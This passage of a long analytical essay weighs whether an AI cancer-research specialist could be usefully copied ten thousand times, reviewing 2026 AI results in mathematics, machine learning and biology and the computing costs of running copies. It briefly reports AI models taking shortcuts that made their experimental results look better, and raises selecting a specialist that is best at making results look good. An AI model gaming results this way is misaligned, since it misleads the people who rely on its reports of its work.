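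| Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, by January 2026 | Three to five big papers away | Hard to score, since nobody agrees on which papers count |

Douglas's forecast had less than a month left. No leading laboratory appears to have released a frontier model that updates its own weights as it works. The closest thing from a large company was probably Google's 27 October post about the sleep method. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* points out that the method works within a fixed architecture and under training rules that people set, and that Google has not put it into a product. A laboratory could have something better in private, since the leading companies keep stronger models to themselves.

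Patel's short-term forecast did better. PaperAgent, in *Why Anthropic and OpenAI Are Adding 'Dreaming' to Their LLMs*, reports that both companies have introduced features called dreaming. Anthropic's version lets agents review their history after a session, and it reportedly raised the share of tasks they completed for Harvey. This sounds like a better way of keeping notes, since nothing described changes the weights. Trajectory, Engram and Cursor do change weights after release, but by retraining, mostly on open models or for narrow products. In 2026, Sequoia Capital's guests from Engram reported that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, had said memory and continual learning still need new breakthroughs.

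Kokotajlo expects the remaining work to go faster than these dates suggest, because AI systems will do much of it. If continual learning is 5 to 15 years away at the current pace, he thinks automated research might shorten that to one to three years. Patel finds this implausible because he doubts that a system without a child's ability to learn could discover the algorithm for learning, which people have failed to find for most of a century.

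Evidence from late 2026 supports at least part of Kokotajlo's view. The evaluation group METR studied AI research at Anthropic, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the study, gives a central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times). AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. If continual learning also advanced at twice the old pace, Patel's 5 to 10 years would become 2.5 to 5. This is only an illustration, because METR measured general capabilities, which had improved for years while the weights stayed frozen.

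## Testing whether the system is a researcher

The second premise of the cancer argument is that the specialist works at the level of a professional researcher. We can judge this without settling whether any system can teach itself a field. A researcher chooses a question, forms a hypothesis, designs a test, runs it, interprets the result, and decides what to do next. AI systems now do some of these steps extremely well, but in almost every test so far, people have done at least one of them.

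The copying argument also depends on who did any physical work, whether the system taught itself the field or engineers trained it, and whether finishing one project made it better at the next. A system that needs people to pick its problems may still be worth copying, but the number of useful copies depends on how quickly people can pick problems.

### Mathematics and computer science

The best results so far are in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it judged significant. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to solve certain problems even approximately.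 According to thezvi's blog post *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model mostly worked from a single prompt, which told it to resolve the problem even if it was "open".

On these figures the model succeeded about 9% of the time. An average result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which anyone can buy. If we assume that each failed attempt took as much, then each success took about 32 hours of thinking, counting the failures. That is still very little for problems that had often defeated experts for decades.

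Some of the results are more secure than others, because only 127 of the solved problems came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). OpenAI also didn't say which problems the model failed to solve. Checking a proof can take longer than finding it. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes OpenAI's account of its proof that Yang–Mills theory, a basic theory of particle physics, exists as a mathematical object. According to that account, the model had a proof in ordinary language by 9 September, but the computer-checkable version took until 16 October.

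In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Anthropic's Claude. The Romanian news article *Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente făcute cu AI* reports that the code for checking the proof is about 17.4 million lines long.

People chose all of these problems, some of them long ago. Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI turned its model on the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous list from 2000, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one of them. The origin of a proof's ideas is also sometimes unclear. The Week's *Proof* reports that two mathematicians, one of them Alpöge, accused OpenAI of drawing on their unpublished work in its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI denies this.

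The Aaronson–Ambainis proof is more informative because its author published a timeline. The conjecture is about polynomials, but it implies that a quantum algorithm answering a yes-or-no question about a string of bits can't, on most inputs, query exponentially fewer bits than an ordinary algorithm. Suppose *p* is a polynomial of degree *d* whose value lies between 0 and 1 for every string of bits *X*. The influence of bit *i* is the average of (*p*(*X*) − *p*(*Xⁱ*))² over all strings, where *Xⁱ* is *X* with bit *i* flipped. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that if *p* varies substantially, at least one bit has a substantial influence.

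*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) shows that if the variance of *p* is at least ε, some bit has influence at least (ε/*d*)⁷. Earlier bounds for the general case shrank exponentially as *d* grew. With the new bound, an ordinary algorithm can imitate a quantum one on most inputs by reading the most influential bit, fixing its value in *p*, and repeating until *p* varies little.

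Turturean, who works at the start-up Physical Superintelligence, chose the problem and built the software in which instances of an unreleased Anthropic model worked together. The instances' work included searching the literature and supervising other instances. Early in the run, they found two older results in combinatorics and set themselves the goal of proving something similar for *fractional certificates*. A fractional certificate gives each bit of a function's input a weight, so that changing the function's yes-or-no answer requires flipping bits whose weights add up to at least 1.

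The model then guessed an inequality which implies, roughly, that a function with small certificates on typical inputs must have an influential bit. It made this guess before any of the other main steps in the timeline, but could prove it only after proving two others. On the third day it had a complete proof, with an exponent of 22. When asked to use its intermediate results on open problems, it also improved the exponent, first to 11 and then to the final 7.

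So the system did nearly everything on the checklist that comes after choosing a problem. In 2023, Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang proposed an inequality as the main step of their plan for the conjecture, and the system even found that this inequality is false as stated.

Other researchers could use the result almost at once. The company announced the proof on 6 November, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026). Four days later, Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder combined a special case of the new inequality with their own method in *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026). Something similar happened in May, when OpenAI disproved a geometry conjecture that had been open since 1946. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*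 reports that people adapted the technique within a week to disprove another major conjecture.

Less famous work seems to divide the labour the same way. For *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), a paper in theoretical computer science, the author chose the questions and directions. Commercially available AI agents found the constructions and proofs, wrote the code to check them, and drafted the text. The author then selected among the results and edited the paper.

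The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers thinks AI went from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a top researcher within 2026, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*. His view looks right for solving problems that somebody else has posed.

### Machine learning

Mathematics is an unusually easy field for these systems because a program can check a proof and nobody has to run an experiment. Machine learning is a somewhat harder test because experiments take time and can give ambiguous results, though they still run entirely on a computer.

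*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that attempts the whole research process. After a person names a subfield, the system writes down research ideas and discards those that are too similar to published papers. It then writes code, runs a branching series of experiments, keeps notes on the results, and writes a paper.

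The team submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6. The team withdrew it, as planned from the start, but the organizers said they would very probably have accepted it otherwise. The other two papers did not meet the bar for acceptance.

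This was a first, but the workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, so three average human papers would have had about a 97% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.3³). The team's own reviewers thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32%. The system's typical failures included naive ideas, code that didn't implement the idea, and inaccurate citations.

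People also picked the most promising outputs at each stage. Yamada and colleagues point out that the system would still have produced the same three papers without this filtering, along with many others, at a greater cost. But a good researcher can usually tell which of their own results are worth submitting.

The team built an automated reviewer that could take over the filtering. It scored 69% on one overall measure of accuracy, compared with 66% for human reviewers in an earlier experiment. But it accepted 45% of the papers the conference had rejected, while the human reviewers made the corresponding mistake 17% of the time. A company that used such a reviewer to filter the work of ten thousand copies would end up with a lot of bad papers. The AI Scientist's papers improved whenever the team gave it a newer model, so a test from 2025 probably understates what the same design could do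 now.

Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained a system on the experimental part of the job (*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*). They made 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers, blacking out one results figure for each task. The system is given the paper and has an hour and a seventh of a powerful chip to reproduce the missing finding. It often can't run the original experiment at full size, so it must decide what to shrink without making the test invalid. One AI model wrote a marking scheme for each task, and another graded the attempts, partly on whether the system had cheated.

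Falck and colleagues trained Faraday, a model with 27 billion weights, on 242 of these tasks. Faraday plans the work and can hand the programming to GPT-5.5, a much larger model. They tested it on the remaining 68 tasks, which came from papers that apply AI to other sciences and were not used in its training. Faraday did better than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of these, and its average score was 6% above Claude's and 8% above GPT-5.5's. Neither of those two models was among the strongest by December 2026. Human experts agreed with the automated grader in cases where it had rated Faraday higher.

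Faraday more often built the mechanism that a paper described, while its rivals more often took shortcuts that made their results look better. This suggests that training can teach an AI some of the habits of a careful experimenter, and that these habits carry over to neighbouring fields. But engineers, rather than Faraday, designed its questions and its training. AI models did produce most of the tasks and marking schemes, which is a small step towards the pipeline that Kokotajlo imagines.

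AI systems are still weak at deciding what to do next. In a loop called autoresearch, an agent changes some code, trains a model briefly, and keeps the change if a score improves. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) argues that loops like this tend to settle into small refinements of the best version so far, because the score can't show which directions to abandon. It proposes keeping records of failed explanations and referring every choice of direction to a program that stores one researcher's taste. That may work well, but the missing judgement still comes from a person.

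### Biology and cancer

Biology experiments need someone to handle the cells. The closest test to the cancer example is one of Co-Scientist, a group of agents that Google built on its Gemini model. The agents propose hypotheses and debate them in a tournament. *Eye on AI*, an article from the American Association for Cancer Research, reports that Google's researchers asked the system which approved drugs might also treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. A panel of 30 experts assessed its proposals, and experts selected the most promising. The researchers then tested five drugs in the laboratory, and three were active against the cancer.

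Three out of five is encouraging, but by a standard calculation it is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The experts' selection also makes it hard to tell how much of the result is due to the system, and the article mentions no comparison with five drugs that the same experts had picked without the system's help. A fairer test would have one laboratory try equal numbers of proposals from the system and from human colleagues, without knowing which were which. Even then, activity against cells in a dish wouldn't show that a drug works in patients, which requires clinical trials.

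Robin, a system from the start-up FutureHouse, did more of the research cycle. Researchers set it to work on dry age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease. It proposed a mechanism to target, suggested experiments, interpreted the results, and revised its hypotheses. Experts again judged which hypotheses were most feasible, and one of the drugs it proposed had the predicted effect in cells. The team estimated that Robin cut the time needed to reach an experiment from more than 300 hours to less than two. However, Robin couldn't write precise enough laboratory instructions, and specialists had to word the prompts for its data-analysis agent carefully.

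Biomni, which began at Stanford, is more of an assistant. Its developers connected a language model to databases and dozens of research tools so it can carry out tasks such as a survival analysis of breast cancer subtypes. They want it to adapt to each scientist over time and get better at suggesting questions. Users have complained that it remembers too little between sessions, and the developers list a limited capacity for "deep biological thinking" among its shortcomings. AACR's article describes no trial in which Biomni ran its own research project.

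A system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden comes closest to doing all of a researcher's work. The Hungarian news site Origo reports that the system combines language models with automated reasoning and laboratory automation. Its builders gave it what biologists know about the genome and metabolism of brewer's yeast, along with earlier studies. The system generates questions, proposes experiments to answer them, evaluates the results, and updates its knowledge. People still set the research priorities and work out what the results mean for the wider field.

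This is less new than it sounds, because Ross King, who led the Chalmers study, had already built a robot called Adam. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) credits Adam with completing, in 2009, the first fully autonomous discovery loop that worked from hypotheses, with a robot doing the bench work. Adam worked only in a narrow and highly structured part of biology. So a machine could complete the whole loop long before language models existed, as long as people made the field small enough. Language models know far more biology than Adam did, but most of them can't do bench work. Experiments on yeast are also easier to automate than experiments on mice with tumours, because yeast grows quickly and cheaply.

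| Case | Who chose the problem | Who or what ran the tests | How the system knew the field | Better at its next project? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's October proofs | OpenAI | The model, with computer checks for 127 problems | General training | Nothing reported |
| Aaronson–Ambainis proof | Turturean | The model, with computer checks | General training and a search of the literature | It reused results within one run |
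| The AI Scientist | People set the theme, the system chose the ideas | The system | General models in a fixed workflow | Only when people gave it a newer model |
| Faraday | Engineers | Faraday, with GPT-5.5 | Engineers trained it on 242 tasks | Yes, during training |
| Co-Scientist on leukaemia | Google's researchers | Google's researchers | General Gemini model | Nothing reported |
| Robin | FutureHouse's researchers | People | Language models with specialized roles | It revised its hypotheses within one project |
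| Biomni | Its users | The system for data analysis, people at the bench | Language model with databases and tools | Intended, but users report poor memory |
| Chalmers yeast system | People set priorities, the system raised questions | Laboratory automation | People supplied the knowledge | It updates what it knows about yeast |

### Choosing questions and improving between projects

In each of these cases, people set the overall goal. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), which compares many such systems, describes the same pattern in others. For example, the biology system Kosmos investigates for twelve hours at a time, but people give it curated data and an objective.

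*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that bigger models and better tools won't be enough to change this. One reason is that AI systems favour problems where success is easy to measure, which are often not the important ones. Another is that their training text contains little about failed experiments or the unwritten knowledge of a laboratory. According to the paper, AI is still useful as a collaborator when people keep at least one part of the process.

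How much this matters depends on the field. Mathematicians have lists of open problems, and posing one takes almost no effort, so OpenAI could try 4,000. Cancer research also has well-known big questions, such as why tumours become resistant to drugs, but most of the skill lies in deciding which of a thousand smaller questions deserves six months of a laboratory's time, and a bad choice wastes that time. The Aaronson–Ambainis run shows that a model can choose good intermediate goals when it can quickly find out whether they work, but nobody has shown this when finding out takes six months.

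The number of people needed to supply questions also depends on how long each project lasts. Suppose a person needs an hour to choose and describe a good question. Keeping ten thousand copies busy would then take about 3,300 people at any moment if each question occupies a copy for three hours, but about 14 if each takes 700 hours, or about a month. So a specialist that can't choose good questions could still be worth copying if it can work alone for long enough on each one.

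The evidence that these systems improve with experience is weaker. The progress that Gowers describes, like that of The AI Scientist, came mostly from companies replacing one model with a better one. The Chalmers system adds to its own knowledge, but only about yeast. None of these tests shows a system doing its tenth project better than its first because of what it learned in between. This is roughly what one would expect while the models' weights stay frozen.

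### The abstraction barrier

A more basic objection is that a model that learned mainly from human text might absorb and recombine human concepts very well but be unable to form new ones. Genewein and colleagues call this possible limit the *abstraction barrier*. They credit the hypothesis to their co-author Alexander Lerchner, who argues that computation alone can't discover new basic concepts, because only something that experiences the world can connect physical reality with symbols.

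Their example is a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge that existed before Newton. They think it very unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity without the concepts of calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

That seems right, but it is a weak argument against AI in particular, because no person in 1650 could have done it either. It took people more than two centuries after Newton and a great many experiments. A fairer test would stop the training text just before a single new concept appeared and let the model request experiments.

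The proofs of 2026 are a partial test of the hypothesis, and the Aaronson–Ambainis proof is a good one to examine because experts have traced the origins of its ideas. In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) find that each main step draws on and extends earlier work. Fractional certificates for yes-or-no functions go back to papers from 2013 and 2016, and two other researchers had proved that polynomials of low degree have small certificates. The central inequality was new, and as far as Blanc and colleagues know, nobody had proved even its simpler form for ordinary certificates. Its proof uses determinants to pair up inputs, a step related to a lemma that David Reimer had used for a different problem.

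So the model proved a new and surprising theorem in a mostly old vocabulary. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) sets a stricter standard: a new basic concept must make possible thoughts that were unavailable before. The Aaronson–Ambainis proof probably doesn't meet it, but neither does most work by human mathematicians. The proof is strong evidence against the practical version of the objection, that systems trained on human concepts will stall on problems people can't solve. Most of the ingredients had been in print for years, but experts who knew them well hadn't found the combination. Cancer biology, whose literature is far too large for anyone to read, may contain many similar opportunities.

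Games provide better evidence of new concepts. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver, who worked on DeepMind's Go-playing systems, on AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself. Over 40 days it rediscovered the standard corner patterns that people had developed over thousands of years, then dropped some of them in favour of its own, which top players now study. Its own patterns are at least modest new concepts that no person supplied.

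AlphaGo Zero had perfect rules and could play as many games as it needed, and a cancer researcher has neither advantage. But the example shows that any barrier depends on how a system learns. Genewein and colleagues note that practice on artificial tasks has begun to use as much computing power as training on text, or more. Newer language models therefore learn more from trial and error than the hypothesis assumes, at least in mathematics and programming.

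Some defenders of the barrier would reply that Go patterns and theorems aren't the right kind of concept, because nobody has to extract them from the physical world. *Abduction Without a Body?* (2026) examines a strong version of this view, on which a system without a body can never form a genuinely explanatory scientific hypothesis, whatever its size or training. One clear counterexample would refute that, but it is hard to agree in advance on what would count as one, because a sceptic can usually trace any hypothesis back to something in the training text.

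People might also fail to notice a new concept. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) cites research suggesting that AI systems can develop abstract concepts that people don't immediately understand, and warns that real insights might look like nonsense at first. Mathematicians may need years to understand the proofs of 2026, and some of those millions of lines could contain an idea worth naming. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) suggests that discovery and understanding may no longer go together.

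Genewein and colleagues add that any new concept about the physical world has to be checked against that world, at the speed of chemical reactions and growing organisms. For cancer research, this part of the objection seems more important than the barrier to forming new concepts, and it applies equally to a system that forms them easily. The barrier would matter mainly for cancers that nobody can treat without an idea that is missing from all of biology, since ten thousand copies of a specialist that can't form such ideas would be no more likely to find it than one copy.

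## Making the copies: what is duplicated, what it costs and how many can run

If a company has an AI cancer specialist worth copying, it can duplicate it in minutes, but running the copies takes a lot of computing power. The number it can run depends on how much computing power each copy uses, what that power costs, and who else wants the chips.

### What has to be copied

The weights are the largest part of the model to copy. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, uses the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model with about 1 trillion weights. At half a byte each, they take up 500 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could carry them to another data center in about seven minutes. Most copies don't need their own file, because instances on the same machine can share one set of weights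 in its memory.

The specialist's notes are tiny by comparison, but its working state is larger. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for every token in a *KV cache* so it doesn't have to recompute them. By Epoch AI's figures, Kimi's cache takes about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens, which would be 35 gigabytes for a million. The company could have the specialist read a million tokens of essential papers once, save the cache, and start every copy from there.

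Tools and access are harder to copy. Each copy needs a computer to run its programs on, accounts for scientific databases, and permission to see patient data. A software company may charge for ten thousand users, and a hospital that lets one AI system read its records may not want to let in ten thousand. METR recommends counting all such costs, including experiments, when measuring what an agent can do for a given budget. In cancer research, the experiments could easily cost more than the computing.

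### How many copies a training cluster can run

The chips that trained a model can also run it, which gives a quick way to estimate how many copies can run. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. Two are for making the prediction, and four are for working out how to adjust the weights. Running the model takes only the first two. Reiner Pope, who heads the chip start-up MatX, uses these figures in *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served*, a blackboard lecture on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

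If a model has *N* weights and trains on *D* tokens, training takes 6*ND* operations. Running it on *M* tokens takes 2*NM*. The two are equal when *M* = 3*D*, so in the time it took to train the model, the same cluster could ideally run it on three times as many tokens. If training took *T* days and each copy uses *q* tokens a day, then

number of copies = 3*D* / (*T* × *q*).

The size of the model cancels out, because a bigger model also needs a bigger cluster to train it in the same time.

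Suppose the company trained its model on 30 trillion tokens in 90 days. The same cluster could then run 90 trillion tokens in 90 days, or 1 trillion a day, which is enough for 100,000 copies using 10 million tokens a day each. The table shows how much this number shrinks under other assumptions.

| Efficiency of running, compared with training | 10 million tokens per copy per day | 200 million | 1 billion |
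|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100,000 copies | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| 30% | 30,000 | 1,500 | 300 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 500 | 100 |

The top row is unrealistic, because training handles long stretches of text at once while a running model writes one token at a time. Pope estimates that running a model is roughly 30% efficient, and says this might be too high. Epoch AI compared its theoretical predictions with 111 real tests and found that the predictions overestimated speed by a factor of five on average, though by less on the busiest systems, so an efficiency of 10% is pessimistic but not absurd.

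The number of tokens a researcher needs is even less certain. Writing 10 million tokens a day means writing about 115 a second, and agents also use many tokens rereading. daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens* reports that 100 coding agents run by Steinberger, who created the agent software OpenClaw, used 603 billion tokens in 7.6 million requests over 30 days. That is about 200 million tokens per agent per day and 79,000 per request, so most of them were probably old context being reread. Rereading takes little compute when the cache is still available, so the middle column of the table is probably too low for agents like these. A billion tokens a day might suit a specialist that follows many lines of thought at once and discards most of them.

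The figure of 30 trillion training tokens may also be out of date. In the lecture, Patel mentioned a rumour, which he admitted was poorly sourced, that a recent frontier model used 150 trillion. If that is right and training still took 90 days, every number in the table would be five times as large.

These estimates all assume that the company stops training its next model and gives the whole cluster to cancer research, which an AI company is unlikely to do. Its cluster could probably run between a few hundred and a few tens of thousands of copies. The ten thousand in the argument is near the upper end of that range.

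### Why copies should share their weights

To write one token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory, and for a single session this takes far longer than the arithmetic. According to Epoch AI, a rack of 72 Nvidia chips needs about 0.9 milliseconds to fetch all of Kimi's weights. With one fetch, the rack can write a token for just one copy or for each of hundreds of copies. Companies therefore process many sessions together, which engineers call *batching*. Pope says that serving users one at a time can cost a thousand times as much.

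The best batch is roughly the one at which the arithmetic takes as long as the fetching. On most current chips, Pope calculates, this means

batch size ≈ 300 × (total weights ÷ active weights).

The active weights are those the model uses for a given token, usually a small fraction of the total in large models. Pope takes the ratio of total to active weights to be 8 for a DeepSeek model, which gives a batch of 2,400 sessions. The formula is only a rough guide. The sizes he quotes for DeepSeek V3, about 700 billion total weights and 37 billion active ones, would give a ratio of 19 and a batch of 5,700. Epoch AI's more detailed calculation for Kimi gives about 870 sessions per rack when each request has 8,000 tokens of input, but only 130 when it has 25,000, because processing longer inputs takes more of the rack's computing capacity.

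Increasing the batch size further saves little, because each session still needs its own arithmetic and cache. Pope therefore doubts that a "slow mode" for patient customers would be much cheaper, although ten thousand AI researchers could presumably tolerate the delay.

Running copies faster is possible but expensive. Patel pointed out that some coding products generate text 2.5 times as fast for six times the price. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) calculates the fastest speed available at each cost per token, and treats the trade-off between speed and cost as basic to running any language model. At the prices Patel cited, the budget for 10,000 ordinary copies would pay for about 1,670 fast ones, which together would do 42% as much work. Fast copies would still make sense for work that has to be done in sequence.

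### What happens when copies keep learning

Ten thousand copies with identical weights fill these batches easily, but forks don't, because weights fetched for one fork are useless to the others. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel estimates that an individual who uses a private set of weights for one session at a time might get less than a hundredth of the normal efficiency.

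A rough calculation from Epoch AI's figures supports this. Suppose each of ten thousand copies writes 10 million tokens a day in response to short requests. If they all share Kimi's weights, about three racks can serve them. But a rack's fast memory holds at most 26 sets of those weights, so ten thousand forks, each with its own weights, would need about 385 racks just for storage, nearly 130 times as many. The gap is much smaller for long inputs. With 128,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 written, copies that share weights would still need about 110 racks.

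This is awkward for the cancer argument, because the copies that learn most from their own work are the most expensive to run. There are some ways around it:

- The company could keep what each copy learns in notes, or in a small LoRA add-on, and leave the shared weights alone. Patel makes an exception for such add-ons in his estimate.
- It could run a few forks with many sessions each. Five forks of 2,000 copies would cost little more than one group of 10,000, but the copies in each group would all learn the same things.
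- It could regularly merge what the forks have learned into one set of weights, if merging works.

Patel concludes that updating the weights favours large organizations, which have enough traffic to keep a private fork in constant use. A cancer institute with thousands of AI researchers could therefore afford its own fork, but a laboratory with five probably couldn't.

### What one copy costs

Steinberger's bill gives a rough idea of current prices. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* puts it at about $13,000 per agent per month, or $3,000 without the faster, more expensive mode he was using. That is $156,000 or $36,000 a year. If a biologist costs an employer an illustrative $150,000 a year, a copy costs about the same at the higher price and about a quarter as much at the lower one. However, these were coding agents, and nobody knows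 whether an AI that was a competent cancer researcher would use more computing or less.

OpenAI's researchers spend similar amounts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest-using tenth were using more than $7,000. For every eight-hour day of human work, the research organization ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work, or roughly one agent per researcher running around the clock.

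The company that owns a model pays much less to run it than its customers do. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, Patel guesses that Anthropic keeps more than 80% of what customers pay to run its Fable models. If the same were true of Steinberger's agents, the computing behind a $3,000 bill would cost less than $600.

Another estimate starts from electricity. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, host Dwarkesh Patel supposes that a gigawatt of computing could sustain about a million AI white-collar workers. His guest Dylan Patel (no relation), founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, says that computing costs roughly $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, apparently per year. A copy would then cost $10,000 to $15,000 a year, and ten thousand copies would cost $100 million to $150 million. The figure of a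 million workers was only an intuition, but the result is within a factor of four of Steinberger's lower price.

Training adds a one-time cost that the copies share. If the specialist costs *F* to train and each copy costs *c* a year to run, then *N* copies cost *F*/*N* + *c* each in the first year. Suppose *F* is $100 million and *c* is $36,000. With 100 copies, each costs more than $1 million. With 10,000 copies, each costs $46,000, and with a million, training adds only $100 to the cost of each copy.

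The company may have to pay *F* more than once. Pope assumes in his lecture that a frontier model is replaced by a better one after about two months. If the specialist's expertise is in its weights, the company has to train each new model in oncology or keep using an old one. Notes would carry over more easily, which is another advantage of using them.

### Choosing which specialist to copy

The company could train a hundred specialists with different reading and practice, test them all, and copy only the best, much as Shulman proposed for brain emulations. A university that finds an exceptional biologist can't copy them.

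If the specialists' abilities follow a bell curve, the best of 10 should be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2, so the benefit grows slowly with the number of candidates. Suppose one standard deviation is 20% of an average specialist's output. The best of 100 would then produce about 50% more than average, and so would every copy of it.

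The gain would be smaller in practice, because no test measures research ability perfectly. If test scores correlate with real ability at *r*, the expected gain is *r* × 2.5 standard deviations. With *r* at 0.5, the 50% advantage falls to 25%. The correlation could be even lower in cancer research, where it can take years to find out whether an idea was any good. The company might also end up with ten thousand copies of whichever specialist was best at making its results look good. Falck and colleagues found that some of Faraday's rivals made their results look better than they were.

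It is also unclear how much the candidates would differ. A hundred specialists trained from the same model might be almost equally good. If the standard deviation of their output were 2% of the average, choosing the best one with a perfect test would raise output by only 5%.

Selection makes more sense when there are many copies. Suppose 99 extra candidates cost $1 million each to train and test, or $99 million in total. With 10,000 copies, that is about $10,000 per copy. If a copy costs $36,000 a year to run, a 25% gain in its output is worth $9,000 a year, so the company recovers the expense in a little over a year. With 100 copies, the extra candidates would cost almost $1 million per copy, which would take about 110 years to recover.

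### Whether copies are getting cheaper

The cost of running a system of fixed ability has fallen very quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year, hardware performance per dollar improves by about 1.5 times and better algorithms cut the computing needed to run a model by about a factor of three. Together, these gains cut the cost of a fixed workload by at least a factor of four each year. In their example, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. At that rate, ten thousand copies that cost $360 million a year now would cost about $22 million a year in two years.

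Prices have fallen even faster than that. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 each year. But they say the cost of useful work might fall more slowly, because more advanced systems may need much more computing and companies may use the new chips for research instead of for customers.

The philosopher Toby Ord is more worried about the first of these. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), he studied a METR chart showing how long a task each model could complete for a given amount of money. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. Ord divided the cost by that length to get an hourly wage for each model, which he compared with about $120 for a human software engineer.

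The models cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour on the tasks that suited them best, but much more near the limit of their ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on the longest tasks it could manage, and it failed half of those. If this pattern held for research, the first system able to do a cancer biologist's job might cost more than employing one.

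Ord calls his evidence moderate. It covered few models, and he suspected that METR's estimated prices for OpenAI's models were several times too high. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) adds that he included only models that were the best available at release, so his data didn't show how much cheaper the same abilities later became. For example, scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 but only 5 million in December. The price per token was higher in December, so the cost fell by a factor of three over those eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI puts the general trend at five to ten times a year, but warns that small, cheap models may do better on benchmarks than in real work.

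Ord and Epoch AI can both be right. In a 2026 study that METR quotes in a footnote, Gundlach and colleagues found that any fixed level of ability gets much cheaper, while the best available performance keeps getting more expensive. The first competent AI cancer researcher may therefore be expensive for a while. If a copy cost $3 million a year at first and the price fell fivefold each year, it would cost $24,000 a year after three years. In that case, the research would speed up a few years after the breakthrough.

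A newer result suggests that long tasks don't have to be expensive even at the start. Jack Clark's newsletter *Import AI* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 rebuilt a complex program in 14 hours for $251. METR and Epoch AI, which set the task, think a person would need 2 to 17 weeks. Assuming a 40-hour week, that is $0.37 to $3.14 per hour of human work. This is close to the cheapest rates Ord found on the tasks that suited models best, and far below the $120 and $350 an hour that GPT-5 and o3 cost near their limits, on much shorter tasks. However, the model could run the original program and compare its own version with it. A cancer researcher has nothing similar to check an idea against, so agents doing that work might spend far more on failed attempts.

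### How many chips there are, and who else wants them

Ten thousand copies would use a tiny part of the world's hardware unless each one needs a lot of computing power. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that in January the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip. Even if each copy needed a whole H100, ten thousand would use less than 0.1% of that.

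In a more demanding case, ten thousand copies might each write a billion tokens a day. Epoch AI estimates that the roughly 48,000 racks of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens per second with a model like Kimi if requests were short, but only 500 million if each had 128,000 tokens of input. The copies would therefore need about 280 racks with short requests, or about 11,000 with long ones, almost a quarter of the total. The 11,000 figure is probably too high for a well-run system, since Epoch AI assumed that each request starts afresh instead of reusing a cache.

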